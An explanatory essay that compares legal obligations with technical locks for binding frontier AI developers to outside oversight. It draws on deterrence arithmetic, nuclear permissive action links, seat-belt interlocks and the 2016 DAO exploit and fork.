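# Technical Enforcement and Legal Commitment as Ways to Bind AI Developers to Oversight

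## Two ways to bind a developer, and how each can fail

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Oversight of such a company means someone outside its management can see what it does with AI, check that against a rule, and act on a breach. There are two broad ways to secure this oversight. Under promises and laws, the developer can still break the rule but faces consequences afterwards if someone finds out. Technical enforcement uses a mechanism in hardware, software or cryptography to block the breach or make it detectable without waiting for a court.

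### One rule in four forms

Consider a rule that no training run may pass 10²⁶ FLOP until an outside evaluator has tested the model as it then stands. FLOP are the arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and their total is the model's training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, calls such a limit a compute threshold.

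The weakest form of the rule is a voluntary commitment. The developer publishes it, perhaps in a safety framework (its policy on dangerous capabilities), but can rewrite it and ordinarily won't be taken to court for ignoring it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that the leading laboratories define safety themselves, judge their own compliance and revise their commitments unilaterally. It also acknowledges that several have delayed or restricted releases after their own tests, so an unenforceable promise can still change what a developer does.

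The same rule might instead be a term in the developer's contract to rent chips from a cloud company. A court could then award damages for breaking it. But ordinarily only the cloud company can sue, and it may choose not to in order to keep a large customer. The two parties can also delete the clause at any time by agreement.

A statute takes that choice away from both. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes close to the example rule, though it restricts deployment rather than training. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar anyone from deploying such a system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, and violators would face a fine of at least $1,000,000 a day. The bill was still a proposal in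 February 2026. Contracts, licences and statutes all create legal obligations, duties that courts or regulators enforce after a breach.

The fourth form is a lock. The chips in the data centre count the operations they perform and stop at 10²⁶ unless they receive a licence with the evaluator's digital signature. This is a blocking control, because it stops the forbidden act. An evidence control would let the developer carry on but produce proof of what it did, such as a signed record of the count sent to a regulator. Much of this technology is still being developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. Most of the highly feasible ones provide monitoring or administrative enforcement, while on-chip metering and hardware off-switches remain in research and development.

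Every such mechanism has a key holder, whoever can change, suspend or override it. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, the legal scholar Günther (2026) recalls Odysseus, who had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without following them. His crew were the key holders. The plan depended on them refusing to untie him, and it would have failed if he had kept a knife within reach. Similarly, a compute lock adds little to a voluntary commitment if the developer can issue its own licences.

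### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Software computes the signature, a short string, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing one character of the message breaks the match. With a sound algorithm and a long enough key, nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature without the private key. In the example, the evaluator signs a licence stating that this developer may train this model with up to, say, 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The chips hold the evaluator's public key and reject any licence whose signature does not match.

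Attestation runs in the other direction, from the chip to an inspector. The chip holds its own private key, which the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to extract. The inspector sends a fresh random number, so nobody can replay an old answer. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signs the fingerprint together with the number, and sends back the result. The inspector checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the approved software. Audits inside secure enclaves depend on this exchange. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs code the owner cannot read or alter.

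The signed answer shows which device replied or which software it was running, but not that the approved software works as intended or that the developer has no second building full of unchecked chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify one another's compliance with rules on data-centre computation, though about five years of serious effort could make it possible. They treat every verification tool as imperfect and expect inspectors to combine several.

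### When a penalty deters

For a developer that weighs costs against gains, a legal obligation deters a breach when

p × F > g

where p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach, F is the penalty, and g is what the developer gains by it. F has a ceiling, because no court can collect more than the developer is able to pay.

Suppose that skipping the evaluation gives a developer a four-month lead worth $2 billion, and that the regulator has a one-in-five chance of discovering and punishing the breach. A $5 billion fine then has an expected cost of only $1 billion, so the breach is still profitable. If the chance of punishment stays the same, the fine must exceed $10 billion to deter the breach. But if the developer has only $6 billion, its expected cost cannot exceed $1.2 billion, however large the fine. Alternatively, the fine could stay at $5 billion if the chance of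 discovery and punishment rose above 40 per cent. The Senate bill's minimum fine comes to $365 million for a full year of violation. That would not outweigh a $2 billion gain even if detection were certain, unless the breach lasted more than five years or a court went well above the minimum.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar inequality to Indian data-protection law, also with illustrative figures. A company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying and risks 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation, so a 3 per cent chance of breach and detection is enough to deter it. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect matters more than the size of the fine. The threshold is 3 per cent here rather than 40 per cent only because the gain is smaller relative to the penalty. A lead in frontier AI could be worth a great deal, which would raise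 the threshold for a given penalty.

A rule can also remove the incentive to breach it without preventing a breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to restrain AI development, either of which might secretly continue. A detection chance of about 32 per cent within a 12-month window is enough to make secretly continuing no better than cooperating. But a country that tried anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. By the paper's formula, reducing that to 10 per cent would take about six times as many findings per month, and verification can, according to the paper, become too expensive for the parties to join willingly. Where a single breach could do lasting harm, a rule-maker who uses only deterrence is therefore relying heavily on the other side to calculate that a breach isn't worth the risk.

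An evidence control raises p, the chance that a breach is detected and punished. If signed records raise p from 20 to 60 per cent, the $5 billion fine has an expected cost of $3 billion and the breach no longer pays. The records deter the breach only because it carries a fine. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an economic model of how AI vendors respond to regulation, likewise concludes that accountability takes "both verifiability and power to act on what is verified".

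A blocking control removes the option entirely or almost entirely. If an attempt to get round the lock succeeds one time in twenty, the expected gain from one attempt drops from $2 billion to $100 million. But if attempts cost little and nobody punishes them, the developer can keep trying, and twenty independent attempts have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. So the lock still needs a penalty for tampering, and somebody has to notice the tampering. The lock also stops some lawful work. If it wrongly halts one in a hundred of the developer's 200 lawful runs a year, at a cost of $10 million per halt, false blocks cost $20 million a year. A fine carries less of this risk because a court hears the defence before anyone pays.

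### Fiat and structure

Lawyers discussed a version of this argument long before anyone proposed locking AI chips. In *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, Cheng (2006) calls regulation by command and later punishment "fiat". The alternative, "structure", arranges things beforehand so that the unwanted act becomes difficult or unprofitable. Cheng imagines a post office that collects outgoing mail in open wicker baskets, from which nosy neighbours steal letters. A legislature committed to fiat would raise the penalties and have police watch a few baskets, while a structural approach would replace the baskets with steel mailboxes.

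Cheng distinguishes two types of structure, which correspond closely to evidence and blocking controls. Type I structures make enforcement easier. For example, a thief is conspicuous if he has to cut through steel or stand in front of a camera. Type II structures prevent the act and need no police. Cheng concedes that the types are ends of a continuum, and a mailbox does some of both.

Cheng argues that legislatures rely far too much on fiat. Bans are easy to enact, and an underenforced ban can be a convenient compromise between interest groups. But the research Cheng cites suggests that certainty of punishment deters much more than severity does, with some effect at a 50 per cent chance of punishment and almost none at 10 per cent. If that is right, p × F overstates how well a large but unlikely fine deters. The research is mostly about individuals, though, and a company with a legal department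 may behave more as the formula predicts. Cheng's example of success is income tax. Americans comply far better on wages, interest and dividends, where employers withhold tax or payers report the income, than on income without such arrangements. The example of failure is speeding, which the authorities leave to speed limits and sporadic patrols.

Cheng's argument carries over to AI only partly. Cheng was writing about offences that ordinary people commit casually, and in numbers too large for any police force to handle. Frontier developers are few and easy to find, and one with billions at stake looks more like the offender whom structure does not stop, such as the mail thief with an acetylene torch. Cheng's preference for regulating central institutions does transfer, because chip makers and cloud companies are central institutions. So does the conclusion that both methods are usually needed,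 structure to reduce the number of violators and fiat to deal with those who remain.

### The case against self-enforcing rules

In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich (2013) describes making a crime impossible as a change from "shouldn't" to "can't", and explains what society loses by it. When a driver breaks the speed limit to get an injured person to hospital, a prosecutor can drop the case or a court can accept a defence of necessity. A car that cannot exceed the limit stops the driver from speeding even in an emergency. Some bad laws have ended only because people broke them. Virginia lost its ban on interracial marriage after Mildred and Richard Loving challenged their convictions. Designers can build in an exception for emergencies, but Rich warns that any exception invites abuse. In a compute lock, the exception would be an additional key that somebody would have to hold.

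Günther worries that people who never have to judge what such rules require may lose the ability to do so, and with it the momentum to change unjust rules. Custers (2023), in *The Right to Break the Law?*, similarly argues, in evolutionary terms, that some room for lawbreaking supplies the variation legal systems need to develop.

*Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) reviews legal theories about control by code. In the 1990s, Lawrence Lessig treated the internet's software and hardware as architecture that constrains people online much as walls do offline. Roger Brownsword gives the example of a golf club that once relied on a rule and a penalty to keep carts on the path, and now has carts with satellite positioning that cannot leave it. In his view, the golfer is no longer subject to a norm, only to a physical limit. Ződi and Bódig answer that the norm now guides the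 people who design, own and configure the carts, and that the law can still reach those people. They set aside worries about freedom and autonomy, so their answer concerns who is responsible and does not rebut Rich's hospital case.

Much of the objection weakens when the bound party is a corporation, because moral atrophy and civil disobedience are concerns about citizens, and a company has a weak claim to a freedom to break safety rules. Two parts of the objection still apply. First, in an emergency, stopping the run can do more damage than letting it continue, and the developer may be unable to reach the evaluator. Second, ordinary legal disputes let the parties contest what a rule means, and rulings adjust the rule over time. Under a lock, the developer has to take that dispute to the key holder, who may have no duty to listen.

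### Gaps, rules and standards

Günther stresses that lawmakers cannot foresee every case to which a norm will apply, and people who write contracts have the same problem. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what happens in some circumstance that matters. Some gaps come from ignorance. Others are sensible choices, because bargaining over an unlikely event can cost more than the event is worth, or because both sides could observe a fact (such as whether the developer made an honest effort) that neither could prove to a judge. These gaps are tolerable as long as the parties can renegotiate or a court can fill them. A smart contract, an agreement that runs as computer code, has no later stage for filling gaps unless its drafters include one. The code will do something in every situation, including those that nobody considered.

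The choice between a rule and a standard depends on the same difficulty. "Stop at 10²⁶ operations" is a rule. Its authors decide in advance what it requires, and a chip can apply it. "Take reasonable care before training a more dangerous model" is a standard. A court decides afterwards what it required by asking what a careful developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time.

Rules are easy to check, but they become outdated. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that better algorithms may sharply increase what developers can get from a given amount of compute. If so, a model trained a few years from now with much less compute than a rule's threshold could be more dangerous than the models the threshold was meant to cover. A standard of reasonable care would still apply to that model, since reasonable care means care by the methods of the day. But it is harder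 to know beforehand what a standard requires, and enforcing it can take years of litigation if the developer has good lawyers.

A lock cannot enforce a standard directly, because nobody knows how to write "reasonable" as a condition that a chip can test. Günther discusses Casey and Niblett's idea of the micro-directive, in which a machine turns a broad goal into an exact command for each case, such as a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one experienced driver on one rainy Tuesday. Micro-directives might let machines enforce standards, but they would also let whoever runs the translating system decide what the standards mean.

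### Rigidity, bugs and circumvention

American cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that kept the engine from starting unless the people in front had fastened their seat belts. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, began requiring it in August 1973 on cars without automatic protection such as air bags. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts this history, which gives an everyday example of each way a mechanism can fail.

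A mechanism fails through rigidity when it does what its designers built it to do in a situation where that is wrong. The interlock's seat sensors responded to weight, so a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. An old sales text on NHTSA's website for a $4.98 device to override the system also mentions a briefcase and a bowling ball.

A bug makes a mechanism do something its designers didn't intend. The cars had a bypass button for starting the engine when the interlock malfunctioned, but according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the button sometimes failed too.

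Circumvention occurs when the mechanism works but the bound party reaches the forbidden result another way. Drivers had silenced an earlier warning buzzer by fastening the belt and tucking it behind the seat. The interlock prevented this by checking that someone sat down before the belt was buckled, so many drivers unplugged the interlock. Similarly, if a lock counts each training run separately, a developer could do two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations and start the second from the model the first produced.

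The interlock worked for a while. In a survey of 19 cities, belt use was about 28 per cent in 1973 cars and about 67 per cent in 1974 cars, but then declined as drivers disconnected or circumvented the device. In October 1974 Congress forbade the agency to require the interlock. Legal obligation worked better in the long run. States passed belt laws from the mid-1980s, and use rose from about 14 per cent in 1984 to about 75 per cent by the early 2000s. The Transportation Research Board attributes this rise largely to laws with well-publicised enforcement.

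The differences between states also fit the deterrence condition. Belt use was 80 per cent in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt and 69 per cent elsewhere. In an earlier comparison, it was 6 percentage points higher where fines and court costs totalled $30 or more. States differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. The lock also did not get a fair trial, because its sensors were unreliable, the belts were clumsy and there was hardly any field testing. But better sensors would not have changed the fact that the people it bound owned the cars, could reach the wiring and elected Congress.

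### Four questions for any arrangement

Whom does the arrangement bind? A condition on a chip exporter's licence, for example, reaches the developer only through the exporter.

A technical mechanism's ability to bind a developer depends on who holds the keys, while a legal commitment without such a mechanism depends on who enforces the rule and whether they would still want to if enforcement became expensive.

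A chip can enforce a rule that is stated exactly, such as a limit on the number of operations, but a rule requiring "adequate safeguards" needs a human interpreter with some independence from the developer.

Breaches differ in whether an outsider can see them and whether anyone can undo them. A regulator that finds a training run in progress can order the developer to stop it. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and strangers have copied them, a court can still impose a fine but cannot get the copies back.

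## Locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe

Around 1960, the United States relied mainly on agreements to prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons in Europe. Allied NATO forces flew many of the aircraft and manned many of the missiles that would carry American warheads. American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads until hostilities began, and the agreements bound the allied forces not to use a weapon until the Americans released it.

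### Custody on paper

In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American nuclear programme, visited 15 installations in 8 countries, from Britain to Turkey, to see how American custody of nuclear weapons worked, according to a State Department summary held by the National Security Archive. They called that custody "fictional" and doubted that the alert procedures complied with American law. They wanted new means of arming and disarming the weapons to prevent misuse.

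Chet Holifield, who led the trip, told a closed hearing in September 1962 that he had found "just a token custody on our part" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Holifield worried about sabotage, seizure of the weapons and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". The aircraft on quick-reaction alert troubled him most, because they stood on the runway with the bombs already aboard. Where Americans still held a missile's warhead, he thought, one could at least argue that the ally possessed only the delivery vehicle.

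Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along as scientific adviser. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, recounts Agnew's later memory of German fighter-bombers carrying American bombs, guarded by a young American soldier. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and started to take off without authorization. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, quotes another version in a survey of the locks, in which the soldier says he would shoot the pilot and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb instead. The details are uncertain, but both versions fit Holifield's testimony that the Americans had little physical control.

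The State Department official who summarised the committee's report was unimpressed and wrote that the members had found "what many of them hoped to find". The committee did see itself as the champion of civilian control over atomic cooperation, but the official did not dispute what its members had seen. A legal remedy was also possible, but the Eisenhower administration had refused the committee's request to propose a clearer statute because a new law would limit its freedom of action.

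### From a switch to a presidential order

The essential hardware already existed. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), which the National Security Archive (2022) has published in declassified form, is an account from inside Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the weapons' electrical systems. Sandia was then fitting warheads with safety switches that closed only when they sensed the conditions of flight. Demolition charges never fly, so Sandia engineer Donald Wilkes had invented a switch for them that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Sandia staff described these switches to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After the European trip, he saw that Wilkes's switch could also keep a weapon unusable until somebody supplied the code.

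During 1961 and early 1962, three high-level committees under military officers or Defense Department officials studied the idea of locking the weapons. Some of their studies recommended no hardware, on the grounds that security measures were enough. The services also objected to the name "prescribed action link" and insisted on "permissive action link", or PAL.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices on 29 May 1962 in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). A lock might serve four purposes, each harder than the last:

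1. stopping a single psychotic individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. He did not review the legal question. Equipment for the fourth purpose needed further development, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

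He estimated the cost of five programmes. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The largest, at about $23 million, covered all the weapons sent to NATO commands, including those that American forces held and those for carrier aircraft in European waters. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962. The committee that had pressed for locks thought this went too far. Holifield saw no need for locks on American ships, where no foreigner could reach the weapons and the locks might cause delay.

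Wiesner had estimated that the work would be finished by August 1964, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put it ahead of other programmes. The work still ran very late. According to Bellovin's Columbia University survey, after armed conflict broke out between two NATO members in 1974, presumably Greece and Turkey, the American defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons had no PALs and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. Full deployment took two more years. Even in 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks.

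During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have PALs. Turkey controlled the missiles but not their warheads. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

### What the lock does

A permissive action link (PAL) is a switch that stays open in the circuit that arms the weapon. When a higher headquarters authorises use, it sends a number to the American custodian. With the first electromechanical locks, the crew entered the number through a portable device that plugged into the weapon. Only the right number closed the switch and let the arming signal through. Some bombs could not easily take this equipment, so the plan was to put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug and keep the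 plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

The first electromechanical locks took four digits, according to most of Bellovin's sources, so a thief trying to guess the code would face 10,000 possibilities. At one attempt every five seconds, trying them all would take about 14 hours. Later locks therefore disable the weapon after too many wrong entries. If a six-digit lock allowed ten guesses, the thief would have one chance in 100,000 of opening it. The newest type in the survey takes 12 digits.

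Someone who ignores the lock and rewires the weapon is harder to stop. Engineers simply attached the first PALs to the electrical circuits, and recognised that an intruder could wire around them. Later they buried the lock deep inside the weapon, and more recent designs enclose the lock or the whole weapon in a protective skin. Piercing the skin does irreparable damage that prevents the weapon from detonating.

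Stein and Feaver, in a 1987 study that Bellovin quotes, trace this approach to work that began at the Livermore laboratory in 1961 and had proved successful by 1964. Trying to bypass one of the later locks disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the plant for reassembly. They reported a belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate the weapon without the code. About ten years earlier, an admiral had claimed only that such locks "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation. Very little of the design is public, so outsiders cannot test the stronger claim.

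### Always and never

Weapons engineers call their goal "always/never". The weapons should always work when the president orders their use, and never detonate otherwise. A lock helps prevent detonation without an order, but it could also stop a weapon from working after a genuine one.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the military's worry to the committee in 1962. Communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and he did not want American forces to have weapons "only to find them inoperative because of destruction of a headquarters". The lock would be working as designed, but it would be too rigid for the circumstances. According to a memo at the National Security Archive, a government task force similarly thought NATO's command posts and communications were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorise their use. The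 task force still wanted the lock developed as a priority.

Wiesner answered that the code could be sent with the order to fire, so any unit able to receive the order could also receive the code. In an emergency, the authorities could also release the codes to American custodians in the field. This would make the weapons as ready to use as unlocked ones, but would also bring back the risks of an unlocked weapon.

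Suppose 100 units are waiting for an order and wartime damage lets it reach only 80. A lock that opens 99 times in 100 disables about one weapon among those 80. The other 20 units get neither order nor code, so their weapons stay locked, whereas without locks their commanders could have decided to fire anyway. Almost all the weapons that the locks make unusable therefore belong to those 20 units. Whether that is a military drawback depends on whether a commander who has lost contact should be able to use nuclear weapons. Lemnitzer feared being disarmed in that situation, while Wiesner's third purpose was to prevent unauthorised use during a battle.

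Stevens also describes reliability problems with the batteries and chargers that powered the early equipment, which two Sandia engineers went to help the troops fix. Stevens worked at Sandia himself, which makes the admission more credible. Some officers believed that civilians had forced unreliable hardware on them and endangered their missions. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals also distrusted Kennedy and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them, although it actually arose from worries about host countries and about enemy troops overrunning the bases.

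The locks eventually won military support because they helped ensure that weapons would always be available when ordered into use. Commanders could scatter locked weapons in a crisis, making them harder to destroy or capture, and still control their use. On its submarines, the Navy relied instead on procedures that involved most of the crew, because no foreign forces had custody of the weapons, capture was unlikely and communications were difficult.

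Stevens gives one clear example of operators choosing readiness over a safeguard. The safeguard was a switch meant to prevent accidental detonation, and Sandia kept it separate from the PAL. The ageing F-4 aircraft could not send a newer bomb the coded signal that closed this switch in flight, so ground crews had to either send the signal themselves or use a bypass switch on the bomb's case. Stevens argued that they should send the signal as late as possible, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force chose to bypass the safety switch when loading the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert with one of the bomb's two detonation safety features disabled.

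### The Minuteman codes

A more famous story concerns Minuteman, the long-range missile that the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, started the dispute with *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). He alleged that the Air Force had set the unlock code to eight zeros because it worried more about delays to a launch than about an unauthorised one. When the House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true, the military replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

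Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the version in force in June 1973, the eight code switches on the launch panel were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. Blair added that, in his experience, the zeros also stayed in place during the firing sequence. The March 1978 manual did include a step for inserting an unlock code.

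He also quoted the official 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. To save money on crews, the command planned to let one crew member sleep on duty. To compensate, it removed the enabling code from the launch centre and installed a panel that needed a code from higher authority. This is strong evidence that crews did not depend on an outside code before 1977, whatever digits the panel showed. The evidence for the zeros themselves is the 1973 manual and Blair's testimony, and the Air Force's denial does not explain the manual. Bellovin attributes the change to Blair's disclosures to Congress, but the command's history supports the staffing explanation.

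The evidence that the Air Force defied Kennedy is weaker. His June 1962 order covered weapons for NATO, which did not include Minuteman. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) postponed a decision on those missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. So the zeros may mean that operators defeated a control they disliked, as Blair believed, or that the Air Force had not yet turned the panel into a real lock. Either way, the crews had everything they needed to enable the missiles. The remaining physical obstacle was that two people had to turn separate keys within seconds of each other, and Bellovin has read that crews worked out how to get around this with a spoon and a piece of string.

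### Why the lock was workable in Europe

The PAL only had to prevent anyone from arming a particular weapon without the correct code. The president and the chain of command decided whether an order was wise or an emergency was genuine before anyone sent the code, so the PAL's design did not have to account for those questions.

The United States owned every warhead and held every code, so an allied pilot who broke the agreement had no code to unlock the weapon. Minuteman crews before 1977, by contrast, had the enabling code inside their own launch centre. The United States could also weaken the European locks by releasing codes early, but its allies could not.

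American laboratories designed both the weapon and the lock, so they could put the switch where an intruder would struggle to reach it and replace early models as they found weaknesses. They could also let a weapon disable itself, because an American plant could rebuild it.

The allies accepted weapons on these terms, and the lock took away no right they had under the agreements, which had never let them fire without American release. Kennedy's order also put locks on American-held weapons in Europe, so it did not single the allies out. The allies also had little room to bargain. Lemnitzer told the committee that Washington had a complete veto over allied purchases of missiles such as the Pershing, though he expected that control to weaken if allies tried to build their own nuclear forces or turned to Britain or France.

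## The DAO: an agreement enforced only by code

The lock on an American warhead in Europe only checked a number, while the president and the chain of command made the judgements. In 2016 a group of programmers launched The DAO, an investment fund with no manager, which they hoped would run without anyone making such judgements. Its rules were a computer program, which also held the money.

### Programs that hold money

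A blockchain is a ledger of transactions, with identical copies kept on many computers. On Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether, users can also store programs in the ledger. Every participating computer runs each program and checks that it gets the same result, so no single operator can change the outcome. A smart contract is a program of this kind that holds money and pays it out according to set rules.

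Werbach and Cornell (2017), in *Contracts Ex Machina*, imagine that Abby insures a farmer, Bob, against heat. Both put up their money in advance. A program takes Bob's premium every month, reads the daily high temperature from a weather website, and pays him a lump sum if the high stays above 100 degrees for more than five days in a row. Abby cannot refuse to pay, so Bob does not need to sue, but both have to trust the website.

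The DAO applied the idea to venture capital. Members bought tokens with ether and voted on which businesses to fund, and the program paid the winners. It raised about $150 million in May 2016, which O'Hara (2017), in *Smart Contracts*, calls the largest crowdfunding campaign in history. Its website explained how the fund worked, but members agreed that the explanation had no force of its own. If it conflicted with the program, "The DAO's code controls", according to the terms quoted in Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*.

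### Payment first, bookkeeping second

To leave, a member had to split off a "child" fund and move a share of the money into it. The program made this payment before it reduced the member's balance. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the flaw to a cash machine that dispenses notes before deducting them from the account.

Suppose the fund holds 1,000 ether and the attacker's share is 10. For each split, the program goes through four steps:

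1. read the member's balance, which is 10;
2. move 10 ether to the child fund;
3. send the member any reward due;
4. set the member's balance to zero.

The attacker's account was a program, and step 3 ran it. The program requested another split. The fund had not yet reached step 4, so it read a balance of 10 again and moved another 10 ether. After 30 requests, each made inside the one before, the child fund would hold 300 ether in return for a share of 10. The fund would carry out step 4 only after that, setting the balance to zero 30 times.

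*Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) estimates that Ethereum's limit on nested requests allowed about 30 rounds. The attacker got around this limit by moving the tokens to a second account just before step 4, so the fund set the balance of an already empty account to zero. The attacker could then move the tokens back and start again. If the program had reduced the balance before paying, the second request would have paid out nothing.

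The DAO's creators knew about this type of mistake and had written an update, not yet installed, that corrected it in the part of the program that paid rewards. Daian showed that the update would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker could still have used the split function. He suspects that reviewers missed the problem because they tend to check functions one at a time, and the danger came from how two of them interacted.

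On 17 June 2016 the attacker began draining the fund and took about 3.6 million ether. Wall (2016), in *Notes from the Vault*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, values the stolen ether at $53 million, and Fortune values it at roughly $60 million. The price of ether was falling fast as the news spread, so the dollar value depends on the hour used to calculate it.

### Theft or fine print

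Investors thought the attacker had robbed them, but Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a blog post from the same day, questioned whether this was a hack at all. Calling an outcome a bug requires a description of what the program was meant to do, and The DAO had none apart from its code. On this view, the attacker had read the code more carefully than its developers. O'Hara goes further, arguing that if the code was the contract, the attacker complied with it and the people who later took the money back broke it.

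A court would ordinarily consider what the parties had meant, but the DAO's members had agreed to terms that gave their intentions no weight. The agreement therefore offered no way to tell a bug from an intended feature. Within days, friendly programmers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining money out of the attacker's reach, and the program processed their withdrawals just as it had processed the attacker's.

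Somebody claiming to represent the attacker offered to return some of the money in exchange for keeping the rest, but the investors' side refused. Wall points out that one side usually tries to renegotiate like this when a paper contract turns out to have a gap.

### Rewriting the ledger

Under The DAO's rules, money in a child fund had to stay there for 27 days. During that time, neither investors trying to leave nor the attacker could take money out of a child fund, which gave everyone time to think.

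One option was to let the result stand, and Gerard, in *The DAO*, reports the argument that the integrity of the system required incompetent contracts to fail. But The DAO had held about a seventh of the ether in circulation, and the attacker's portion alone was large enough to destabilise Ethereum.

A milder intervention was to block the funds. Miners, the people whose computers then added transactions to the ledger, would refuse any transaction that touched the attacker's child fund. But a miner often could not tell what a program would touch without running it. An attacker could therefore flood the network with long computations that reached the blocked fund only in their last step, and miners would waste the work of running them.

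That left a hard fork, a rewrite of the ledger in which users install new software with different rules. Anyone who keeps the old software ends up on a separate ledger. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no single body, including the foundation, could make this decision. The foundation still had to release its software with a default setting, so it let ether holders choose the default in an online poll.

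On 20 July 2016 the new software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and rescuers' funds into a recovery contract, where members could exchange every 100 tokens for one ether. Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, called the transfer an "irregular state change" and reported that roughly 85 per cent of miners had adopted it. A minority kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the ether.

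Humans had always been able to override The DAO's code, although nobody had designed a way to do it. Any majority of users and miners could do so by agreeing on a new version of the ledger. *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019) argues that this is true of every blockchain, because what a program does depends on the system that runs it, and users collectively choose that system. Before July 2016, a member of The DAO might have believed that the code settled everything, but afterwards enforcement also rested on an expectation that the majority would not overturn the result.

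Wall thinks a community makes a poor judge, because its members may vote according to their own commercial interests. Parties to financial contracts usually choose a court in London or New York because the judge has no stake in the outcome. Because so much of the currency was invested in The DAO, many of the people deciding its fate probably had money in it.

### Funds that nobody could release

The opposite failure came in November 2017. Parity Technologies, which made Ethereum software, supplied wallets that paid out only when several people had signed. To keep the wallets small, Parity stored their instructions in one shared program, but it neglected to give that program an owner. A user claimed ownership and then triggered the program's self-destruct function, apparently by accident. The ether remained in the wallets, visible on the ledger, but the wallets no longer had instructions for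 sending it. This froze more than 500,000 ether in 587 wallets, then worth about $150 million.

The wallets' owners could still sign, and there was no thief to chase or bargain with, but Parity had no key that could restore the shared program. The only remedy was another fork, which a Parity developer proposed in April 2018. Ether holders voted against it in a poll, and the money stayed frozen. The loss in dollars was more than twice what the attacker had taken from The DAO, so its size cannot explain why only The DAO's victims got a fork. A likelier reason is that the DAO loss threatened Ethereum as a whole, while the Parity loss fell on a limited group of wallet owners.

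A very small mistake can create this sort of trap. *Transactional Scripts* (Cohney and Hoffman, 2020) describes Lockdrop, a program for locking up deposits of ether. After sending each deposit to a new address, Lockdrop checked that the balance there equaled the amount it had just sent. Anyone could have made that check fail, and permanently frozen the process, by sending a little ether to the next address in advance.

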